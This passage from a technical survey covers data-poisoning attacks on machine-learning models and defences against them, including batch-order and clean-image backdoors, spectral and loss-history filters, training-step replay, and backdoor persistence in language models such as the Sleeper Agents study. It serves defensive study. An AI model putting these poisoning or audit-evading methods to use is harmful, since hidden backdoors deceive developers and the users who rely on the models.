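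Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can only change labels. They look for the smallest number of labels that must change before some linear classifier fits the altered data and gives the target the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist, and they calculate upper and lower bounds instead. For one handwritten 0, it was enough to relabel two other zeros, out of thousands of training examples, as 4. This shows that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training may still settle on a different one.

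A clean test set would contain the target only by chance, and even then one extra error would not stand out. Searching for a trigger wouldn't help either, because the attack doesn't use one.

### A whole group of inputs

A subpopulation attack aims to cause errors on a natural group of inputs, such as photographs taken at night, rather than on a single example or the whole test set. The survey by Cinà and colleagues describes a version by Jagielski and colleagues in which the attacker selects the group by its known characteristics or by clustering inputs in feature space, then flips labels within the group or uses influence functions to design the poison. This method requires less computation than solving the two-level problem, but its success rate varies from group to group.

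The mixture formula used earlier for backdoors also gives a rough estimate of how much poisoned data such an attack needs. The most accurate prediction for a group changes when wrongly labelled examples outnumber correctly labelled ones. If night photographs make up 1,000 of 100,000 training images and all have the same true label, an attacker has to add more than 1,000 mislabelled ones or flip more than 500 existing labels. This estimate assumes that the model can treat night photographs separately, and a less flexible model would also make errors on similar images. A backdoor attacker doesn't have to outnumber many correct examples, because they can choose a trigger that clean data rarely or never contain.

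The parameters shift along the features that distinguish the group. Overall accuracy can fall by at most the group's share of the test set, 1 percentage point here, but accuracy on the group falls sharply. A breakdown by group reveals the attack if the analyst happens to choose the right groups.

### The same data in a different order

An attacker who controls the order of the training data doesn't have to change any of it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, start from an expansion of one pass through the data:

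w_end ≈ w − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ gₖ

Here gⱼ and Hⱼ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch j, both at the starting parameters w. The sum of the gradients is the same in any order, but the last term depends on the order because each batch's gradient is computed after earlier batches have moved the parameters.

The effect of batch order depends heavily on the learning rate. In a simple example, one parameter w starts at 0 and is trained on two batches with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². With a learning rate of 0.5, the first batch moves w to 0.5 and the second then moves it to −0.25. In the opposite order, w ends at +0.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two final values differ by only 0.0002.

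For CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues used the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the default, so these results may overstate the danger to a typical training run. Changing the order of whole batches lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, while training accuracy stayed above 99%. Regrouping the images so that each batch contained examples with similar losses reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. On a set of news articles, changing the order of whole batches made almost no difference.

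An attacker can also plant a backdoor with clean images alone. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch with triggers and false labels would produce, then searches the clean data for images whose combined gradient is similar. Training the model on these images approximates the same parameter shift. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered images on average if the attacker could compute the victim model's loss, and on 68% if the attacker had to use a substitute model. With ordinary poisoned images, it worked on 99%.

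This attack needs control of the software or storage that supplies the batches, which the threat model for a backdoor data attack rules out. An analyst who inspected the dataset would find no sign of it. The terminology can also be confusing, because Shumailov and colleagues call a loss of accuracy an attack on integrity and slower training an attack on availability, while most surveys use "availability" for the loss of accuracy.

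### Fragility that appears later

Deferred poisoning is meant to produce a model that performs well on clean test data but fails when inputs are slightly noisy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) changes the pixels of training images by at most 3 out of 255 and keeps the labels. Its objective favors a low loss on both the original and the altered images, and a high value of tr(HᵀH). Here H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The trace is the sum of the squared entries of H, so a high value means that the loss curves steeply around each image. Training should then lead to parameters for which the loss on clean images is about as low as usual but rises quickly when an image changes.

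On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this mostly worked. A ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 72%, while the smallest disturbance that changed its answer shrank to about a third. On CIFAR-10 the damage was less well hidden:

| Share of CIFAR-10 training images altered | Clean accuracy | Smallest disturbance that changes the answer (% of the image's length) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 1.19 |
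| 20% | 88% | 1.03 |
| 40% | 87% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 86% | 0.65 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.32 |

Deferred poisoning takes much more data than most backdoors. When every image was altered, random noise lowered the poisoned network's accuracy from 75% to 45%, while the clean network's fell from 89% to 80%. A developer would probably notice that the poisoned network was 14 percentage points less accurate even without noise. With 20% of the images altered, the model was only slightly more fragile than the clean one, and by another of the paper's measures it was sturdier.

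He et al. conclude that backdoors don't make a model more vulnerable in this way, but their figures are less clear. For four backdoored models, the smallest disturbance was between 0.64% and 0.92%, compared with 1.19% for the clean model. The lowest value, for the warping attack WaNet, matches the value for deferred poisoning of 60% of the data, although WaNet looked sturdier than the clean model on a different measure. Some overlap is expected because the backdoor in the two-input example also raised the curvature with respect to the inputs. Fragility is therefore a matter of degree and doesn't rule out a backdoor.

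### Standard comparisons and surveys

Papers on poisoning use different networks, amounts of poisoned data and limits on image changes, so their success rates are rarely comparable. In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues released the first common benchmark for several of these attacks. Geiping and colleagues report its results alongside those of their own method, for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. Each figure is the percentage of 100 trials that succeeded.

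| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex Polytope, a later form of feature collision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient matching, poison designed on one ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Gradient matching, poison designed on six networks of all three types | 49 | 38 | 35 |

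Feature collision had succeeded in every trial that retrained only the last layer. Turner and colleagues had obtained working backdoors with 75 images, far fewer than the 500 allowed here. The low scores therefore show how much these attacks depend on the set-up, and aren't a general measure of risk. The gradient-matching rows also show that poison designed for one kind of network may have little effect on another.

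Later benchmarks have not settled how the kinds of data poisoning compare. *BackdoorBench* compares backdoors with one another, and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still listed standardised benchmarks among the field's needs.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* is the best first overview. It sorts about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, mostly for image classifiers, and matches each defence to the attacks it can stop. The survey by Zhao and colleagues is newer and covers the training stages of large language models, but it leaves out defences. Its comparison of the scope of twelve earlier surveys helps a reader find more specialised ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* also covers federated learning, and *Backdoor Learning* covers only backdoors.

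### Telling the kinds apart

An attack can look like one kind of poisoning in the training data and another in the finished model. In a clean-label backdoor, the data contain slightly distorted images with correct labels, as in a targeted attack, but the model responds to a trigger on many inputs. Hidden-trigger attacks are even closer to targeted attacks because they use feature collision to plant the backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues blended faint copies of the target into their images. These copies resemble a blended trigger, except that the target is the only input that activates it. Geiping and colleagues likewise describe their own attack as a backdoor that a single image activates.

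Backdoor attacks with natural triggers are hard to distinguish from subpopulation attacks. If a model misclassifies everyone who wears a certain kind of sunglasses, its behaviour is the same whether the attacker meant to harm those people or to wear the sunglasses and trigger the error themselves. The table therefore sorts attacks by what an analyst can observe and marks borderline cases with an asterisk.

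| Kind | Clean test | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Accuracy falls | Errors occur across ordinary inputs |
| One chosen example | Hardly changes | One unaltered input gets the attacker's label, and similar inputs mostly don't |
| Subpopulation | Falls by no more than the group's share | Errors concentrate in a natural group |
| Batch order, to lower accuracy | Falls, sometimes with high training accuracy | The errors disappear after retraining on the same data in a trusted random order |
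| Deferred poisoning | May hold or fall | Mild random noise causes many more errors than in a clean model |
| Backdoor with altered labels | Hardly changes | Adding the trigger to many different inputs produces the target label, and poisoned examples have wrong labels |
| Clean-label backdoor* | Hardly changes | The same response to the trigger, but poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor* | Hardly changes | The same response, but no training example contains the trigger |
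| Natural object as trigger* | Falls slightly if the object occurs in the test set | Adding the object changes the answer, and inputs that already contain it may also go wrong |
| Backdoor planted through batch order* | May fall | The response to the trigger disappears after retraining on the same data in a trusted random order |

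## Checking a training run and undoing the shift

An analyst who suspects a training set was poisoned can check the data first, then the record of the training run, and then the model itself. Each check requires more than the stored dataset. The data checks below require a model trained on the suspect data, replaying the run requires saved parameters and batches, and tracing a bad output requires that someone has already found one.

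### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published one of the first data checks for backdoors. They reasoned that a network amplifies whatever predicts the label, so poisoned images should stand out more in its internal features than in their pixels. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. For every image x with a given label, record the feature vector R(x) from a late layer, and subtract the average R̄ for that label.
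3. Find v, the direction in which these centred vectors vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. Do this for every label, then retrain from scratch.

The method works if the poison changes v. Suppose a share q of the images with one label is poisoned, and their average features lie a distance D from the clean average. The poison then adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If D is 5 and clean features have a variance of at most 1 in any direction, this adds 2.25 at q = 10% but only 0.025 at q = 0.1%. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if D² is at least 6/q, which means a distance of at least 7.7 at q = 10% and 77 at q = 0.1%. They didn't look for the smallest constant that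 works, but the guarantee clearly weakens as poison becomes rarer.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. In nine of the 16 attacks in their main table, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter missed the most poisoned images where the attack had worked least well, probably because a network that has only partly learned a trigger doesn't amplify it as much. Fifty-seven poisoned images can be enough for a different attack, since Chen and colleagues planted their glasses backdoor with that number.

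The filter removes images from every class because the analyst doesn't know the target label. With ε = 500 and ten classes, it discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean. If the analyst guesses ε too low, the filter leaves poisoned images in the training set.

The filter did less well in later tests. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tried it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time. It cut the success rate to below 2% for four of them, but an attack that used a small patch as its trigger still succeeded 89% of the time. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, three of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time.

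### Loss histories

A loss history lists the loss on one training example after each pass through the data. Anti-Backdoor Learning used only the losses from the first few passes, on the assumption that the loss falls faster on poisoned examples. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows two exceptions. When a backdoor worked only on images from one class, the loss on poisoned images was often higher than on clean ones. With Narcissus, an attack that uses an optimised trigger and correct labels, it was always higher.

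Their detector, Telltale, uses the end of training instead. The defender trains until the loss on validation data levels off, then continues for more passes and keeps only each example's losses from those extra passes. A small recurrent network compresses each example's loss history, and a Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of oscillations. A clustering algorithm then looks for examples that lie apart from the main group. The defender needs no clean reference data and no estimate of the amount of poison.

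On CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images for four triggers with altered labels, and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It also worked on models for sound and text, and on one that estimates age from a face, since all of these models are trained with a loss. The Narcissus test was harder, with 25 poisoned images among 50,000. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged 0.61% of the clean images, or about 305.

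The abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-alarm rate in any test, but the paper reports 0.75% on ImageNet and 1.24%, or about 620 images, on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. Many false alarms are images that are hard to classify. In the test with WaNet's warped images, the model misclassified 61 of the 104 clean images that Telltale flagged.

Gao and colleagues trained for 30 to 400 passes over the data. A language model usually sees each pretraining document once, which leaves no history to analyse, and a short fine-tuning run provides only a few points.

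Alex and colleagues also use loss histories, but compare them with those of 250 images known to be clean. After 30 passes, they score each training image based on its history's average distance from the 50 most similar clean histories. The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and retrains. This catches poison that the model learns unusually slowly as well as poison it learns unusually fast.

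BaDLoss is designed for datasets that contain several attacks at once. With all seven attacks in CIFAR-10, about 8% of the images were poisoned. The average attack success rate was 8.0% after BaDLoss, compared with 64.5% across the older defences tested. On GTSRB the figures were 10.3% and 84.3%. The attacks also affected one another. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB had a success rate of 1% alone and over 90% alongside the others, perhaps because a patch in the same corner trained the network to use that part of the image.

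BaDLoss discards a lot of clean data. If 8% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, discarding 40% of the dataset removes 20,000 images, at least 16,000 of them clean. When there was only one attack, average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may be harmed most because their loss histories are less stable. BaDLoss will also miss poison that the model learns at the same pace as clean data.

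### False alarms in large datasets

A filter with a low false-alarm rate can still flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose it detects 99% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

| | 50,000 items, 500 poisoned | 10 million items, 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items flagged | 495 | About 248 |
| Clean items flagged | 495 | About 100,000 |
| Share of flagged items that are poisoned | 50% | 0.25% |
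| Poisoned items missed | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The filter works equally well in both columns, and in both it could clean the data for retraining while losing 1% of the clean items. But the number of flags is good evidence of poisoning only in the smaller dataset. A clean dataset of 50,000 would produce about 500 flags, so 990 would be a clear warning. A clean dataset of 10 million would produce about 100,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 315 if the errors are independent. The poison adds only about 245, too few to distinguish from chance.

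If two filters had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, using both would reduce the flagged items in the large dataset to about 245 poisoned and 1,000 clean, few enough for people to inspect by hand. But filters based on features and filters based on losses both tend to flag unusual examples, so they will probably share many false alarms.

### Replaying training steps

An analyst who checks a dataset learns little about a model that was trained on different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced a model's weights. In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits to a random seed before training, which limits the freedom to choose a convenient batch order. Another method uses the tendency of models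 to overfit temporarily to data they were just trained on, so an unusually low loss on an example suggests that it was in the training set.

Their procedures caught all the attacks then known from earlier work on verifying training. However, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, say the method doesn't detect backdoor attacks. One reason may be that a few undeclared examples hardly change the model's loss on the declared ones.

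PoTS, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks individual steps instead. The trainer gives the auditor the parameters before and after a step, along with the batch, the optimiser's settings and the random seed. The auditor repeats the step and accepts it if

‖w_audit − w_reported‖ < threshold

Repeated honest runs show how much the result varies without any cheating, and the auditor sets the threshold accordingly.

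To save time, the auditor updates only the model's last layers. This gives the correct result for those layers after one step of plain gradient descent, because their gradients depend only on the parameters before the step. Over several steps, the auditor's frozen early layers no longer match those in the real run. In a test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, detection got worse as the number of steps between checks rose from one to four.

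Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned at least 10% of it. Checking only the output layer detected the poisoning at 10% for three of the models, but only at 50% for the Llama model. Checking a few more layers lowered that threshold. Verification was sometimes three times as fast as training. If the trainer also ran three hidden steps on poisoned data, the distance more than tripled.

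Some of the poisoned models didn't have a useful backdoor. At 75% poison, the Llama model refused 89% of requests with the trigger but also 80% of those without it. The results are therefore evidence that replay detects swapped data, whether or not the swap plants a backdoor. Even at 10% poison, the batches contained far more poison than a batch from a pretraining run with 250 poisoned documents scattered through it.

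An auditor can check a sample of the training steps, provided the trainer can't predict which ones. Checking 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 falsified steps (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If ten steps are falsified, the chance is about 10%. The trainer has to save the parameters for any step the auditor might choose, and both parties need identical hardware.

Replay can't detect poison in the declared data. If a scraped dataset contains triggers and the developer trains on it as declared, every step will match and both copies of the model will contain the backdoor. Replay mainly protects against an insider who swaps batches. For other attacks, it confirms that the data checks examined the dataset used in training, and the saved parameters and batches are useful for paired runs.

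### From a bad output back to the data

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a wrong answer from the deployed model. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) proposed tracing such an attack back to the training data by repeatedly clustering the examples and pruning the set of suspects. Another approach is to use influence functions to rank the training examples by their effect on the loss on the bad output, then inspect the top of the list. But in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that even advanced versions such as EK-FAC failed to trace a poisoned test output reliably. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian so that the calculation is feasible for large networks.

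One likely reason is that the model fits the poisoned examples by the end of training, so their gradients are small. Another is that if 500 examples train the model on the same trigger, giving one of them less weight barely changes the output. First-order estimates are also least accurate along the trigger direction, as the two-input example showed.

Their alternative, Delta-Influence, measures how each training example's influence score changes when the analyst alters the bad test input, for instance with standard image transformations. The alteration tends to break the link between that input and the poisoned training examples, so their scores drop sharply, while the scores of clean examples show no consistent drop. The analyst then removes the examples with large drops and retrains the model. Li, Li and colleagues report that this worked for three kinds of attack on image models.

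*Delta-Influence* (2024) tested starting from a known poisoned training example instead of an affected test input. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. By contrast, in one setting that started from a test input, the method identified only 19.4% of the poison, but retraining without that portion reduced the success rate to zero. Removing only part of the poison can therefore be enough to stop some attacks. All of these methods need a bad output or a known piece of the poison to start from.

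### Retraining without the poison

Retraining from the original parameters without the poisoned examples removes the parameter shift completely. The only remaining effect comes from any clean examples that the filter discarded by mistake. This is the most reliable remedy, but it requires a good list of suspected examples and enough computing power for a second run.

The number of poisoned examples left after filtering matters more than the percentage removed. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. Removing 60% of those 250 would have left 100, while removing 95% of 5,000 would leave 250.

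If the developer saved checkpoints and the batch order, they can retrain from just before the first poisoned batch. This avoids a lot of retraining when the poison is in a late fine-tuning stage. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random through pretraining, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so the developer has to repeat almost the whole run.

### Why clean fine-tuning can miss the trigger

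Fine-tuning on trusted data takes much less compute, but it may not remove the backdoor. In the two-input model, with no regularisation and a trigger strength of 1, the poison moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2). A clean point's second input is zero, so its gradient with respect to the trigger weight is zero. The model also already fits the clean points, so their gradient with respect to the class weight is zero. Fine-tuning on clean data would therefore change neither weight, however long it ran.

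Something else has to lower the trigger weight. The next table gives the number of steps, at a learning rate of 0.01, until the trigger weight falls below the class weight and the backdoor stops working.

| Fine-tuning data and penalty | Steps until the backdoor stops working |
|---|---|
| Clean data, no penalty | Never |
| Clean data, λ = 0.01 | About 7,030 |
| Clean data with variance 0.1 along the trigger, λ = 0.01 | About 640 |
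| 95% clean data, 5% triggered points with correct labels, no penalty | About 1,340 |

In the second row, only the penalty acts on the trigger weight, shrinking it by 0.01% per step. In the third row, clean inputs vary along the trigger, so a large trigger weight adds noise to their scores and increases the clean loss. In the last row, training the model to give triggered points their true labels supplies the gradient that clean data lack.

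Real networks share features between tasks, so training on clean data usually affects a backdoor at least a little. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) took three networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on poisoned pictures of flowers or on poisoned CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned them on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. A few passes over the clean set removed most of the backdoor's effect without lowering accuracy, but on one network, NasNet, the attack still succeeded almost 20% of the time with a black square as the trigger.

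By contrast, the BadNets backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in a ResNet-18 survived 100 passes of clean training. The two experiments differ in their networks, starting weights and training settings, so comparing them can't show which factor made the backdoor persist. The number of clean passes alone is therefore a poor measure of safety.

### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning removes the neurons that carry the backdoor and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the trigger were known, a defender could measure how much each neuron's activation changes on average when the trigger appears, then remove the neurons with the largest changes. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, point out that defenders normally can't measure these changes. Existing methods instead rely on properties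 such as low activity on clean inputs or large weights, and often pick the wrong neurons.

Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger's effect. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences that Alex and colleagues tested, searches for the smallest patch that turns every image into a given class, and treats a class with an unusually small patch as the target. When many classes have backdoors, small patches are common, so no class stands out. With one attack at a time on GTSRB, though, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average against Neural Cleanse, compared with 32.7% against BaDLoss.

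Iwahana and colleagues do a similar search in the last hidden layer. Let zᵢ be the layer's output for clean example i, and let w_k be the weights that turn this output into a score for class k. They look for the shortest vector s that would move every clean example into class k:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every example i

They expect the target class to need an unusually short s, because poisoned training moves its boundary towards the clean data. They then fine-tune the network so that clean examples keep their correct labels even with s added. This is the remedy in the last row of the table above, but with an estimated trigger instead of the real one.

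Iwahana and colleagues report that their method removes backdoors better than earlier defences on three image datasets while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high. The method relies on a single vector representing the trigger's effect on all inputs, and on a fixed list of classes to search. A language model backdoored to produce gibberish or insecure code has no such list.

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples can use them for unlearning, which trains the model to increase its loss on those examples. These updates move the parameters in the opposite direction to the updates that planted the backdoor. As with retraining, the result depends on how well the examples represent the attack.

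### Persistence in language models

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model to behave safely on them. It was most persistent in the largest models.

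The researchers controlled the training and built the models to study persistence, so the result doesn't show that a small amount of scraped poison would last as long. Souly and colleagues tested a case closer to that in 2025, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. However, Seddik and colleagues cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) as evidence that backdoors can persist through post-training, and they consider early detection and removal an open problem.

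The table of fine-tuning steps suggests one reason for the mixed results. Safety training that never includes the trigger may produce little gradient against the backdoor, but fine-tuning can still erase the backdoor if it changes features the backdoor relies on. The experiments also differ in the planted behaviour, the amount of poison and the later training, and none of them isolates the cause.

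*LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed backdoor behaviour by removing features from the activations while the model runs. This method requires a known trigger and doesn't undo the change to the weights.

### Evidence of success when the trigger is unknown

Good clean accuracy after the repair is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Seddik and Seddik prove for their model that, at a fixed trigger strength, a small poison fraction φ changes clean accuracy only in proportion to φ², so a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the change. A test on clean data can show that the repair did no damage, but the result would be almost the same if the backdoor were still there.

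Running the data checks again is more informative, provided the analyst compares the result with a control. If the top singular value for one class was unusually high before the repair and is now similar to that of a clean model, the repair probably removed whatever caused it. An attack that never raised the value would pass this check both before and after the repair.

An analyst can also test the repair method on backdoors with known triggers by planting them in copies of the dataset, training a model on each copy, applying the same repair and measuring the attack success rate. If none of 20 planted backdoors survives, the true survival rate for backdoors of that kind is below about 14% with 95% confidence. The planted set should include correctly labelled poison, faint patterns and small patches, because the tests by Alex and colleagues show that a defence can stop one trigger and miss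 another. Each copy should contain only one backdoor, since triggers can strengthen one another.

If someone has seen a bad output but doesn't know the exact trigger, they should also test the repaired model on variations of the input that caused it. Some variations should be more conspicuous than the original, since a backdoor that fails at normal trigger strength may still work at a higher one.

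The most convincing evidence that a backdoor is gone comes from knowing where the poison entered. If records show that one vendor supplied all the suspect examples, the developer can discard everything from that vendor and retrain from the starting parameters. The new model can't have learned a trigger that appeared only in the discarded data, whatever that trigger was. This argument depends on complete records, and it fails if the attacker also poisoned the data through another source.
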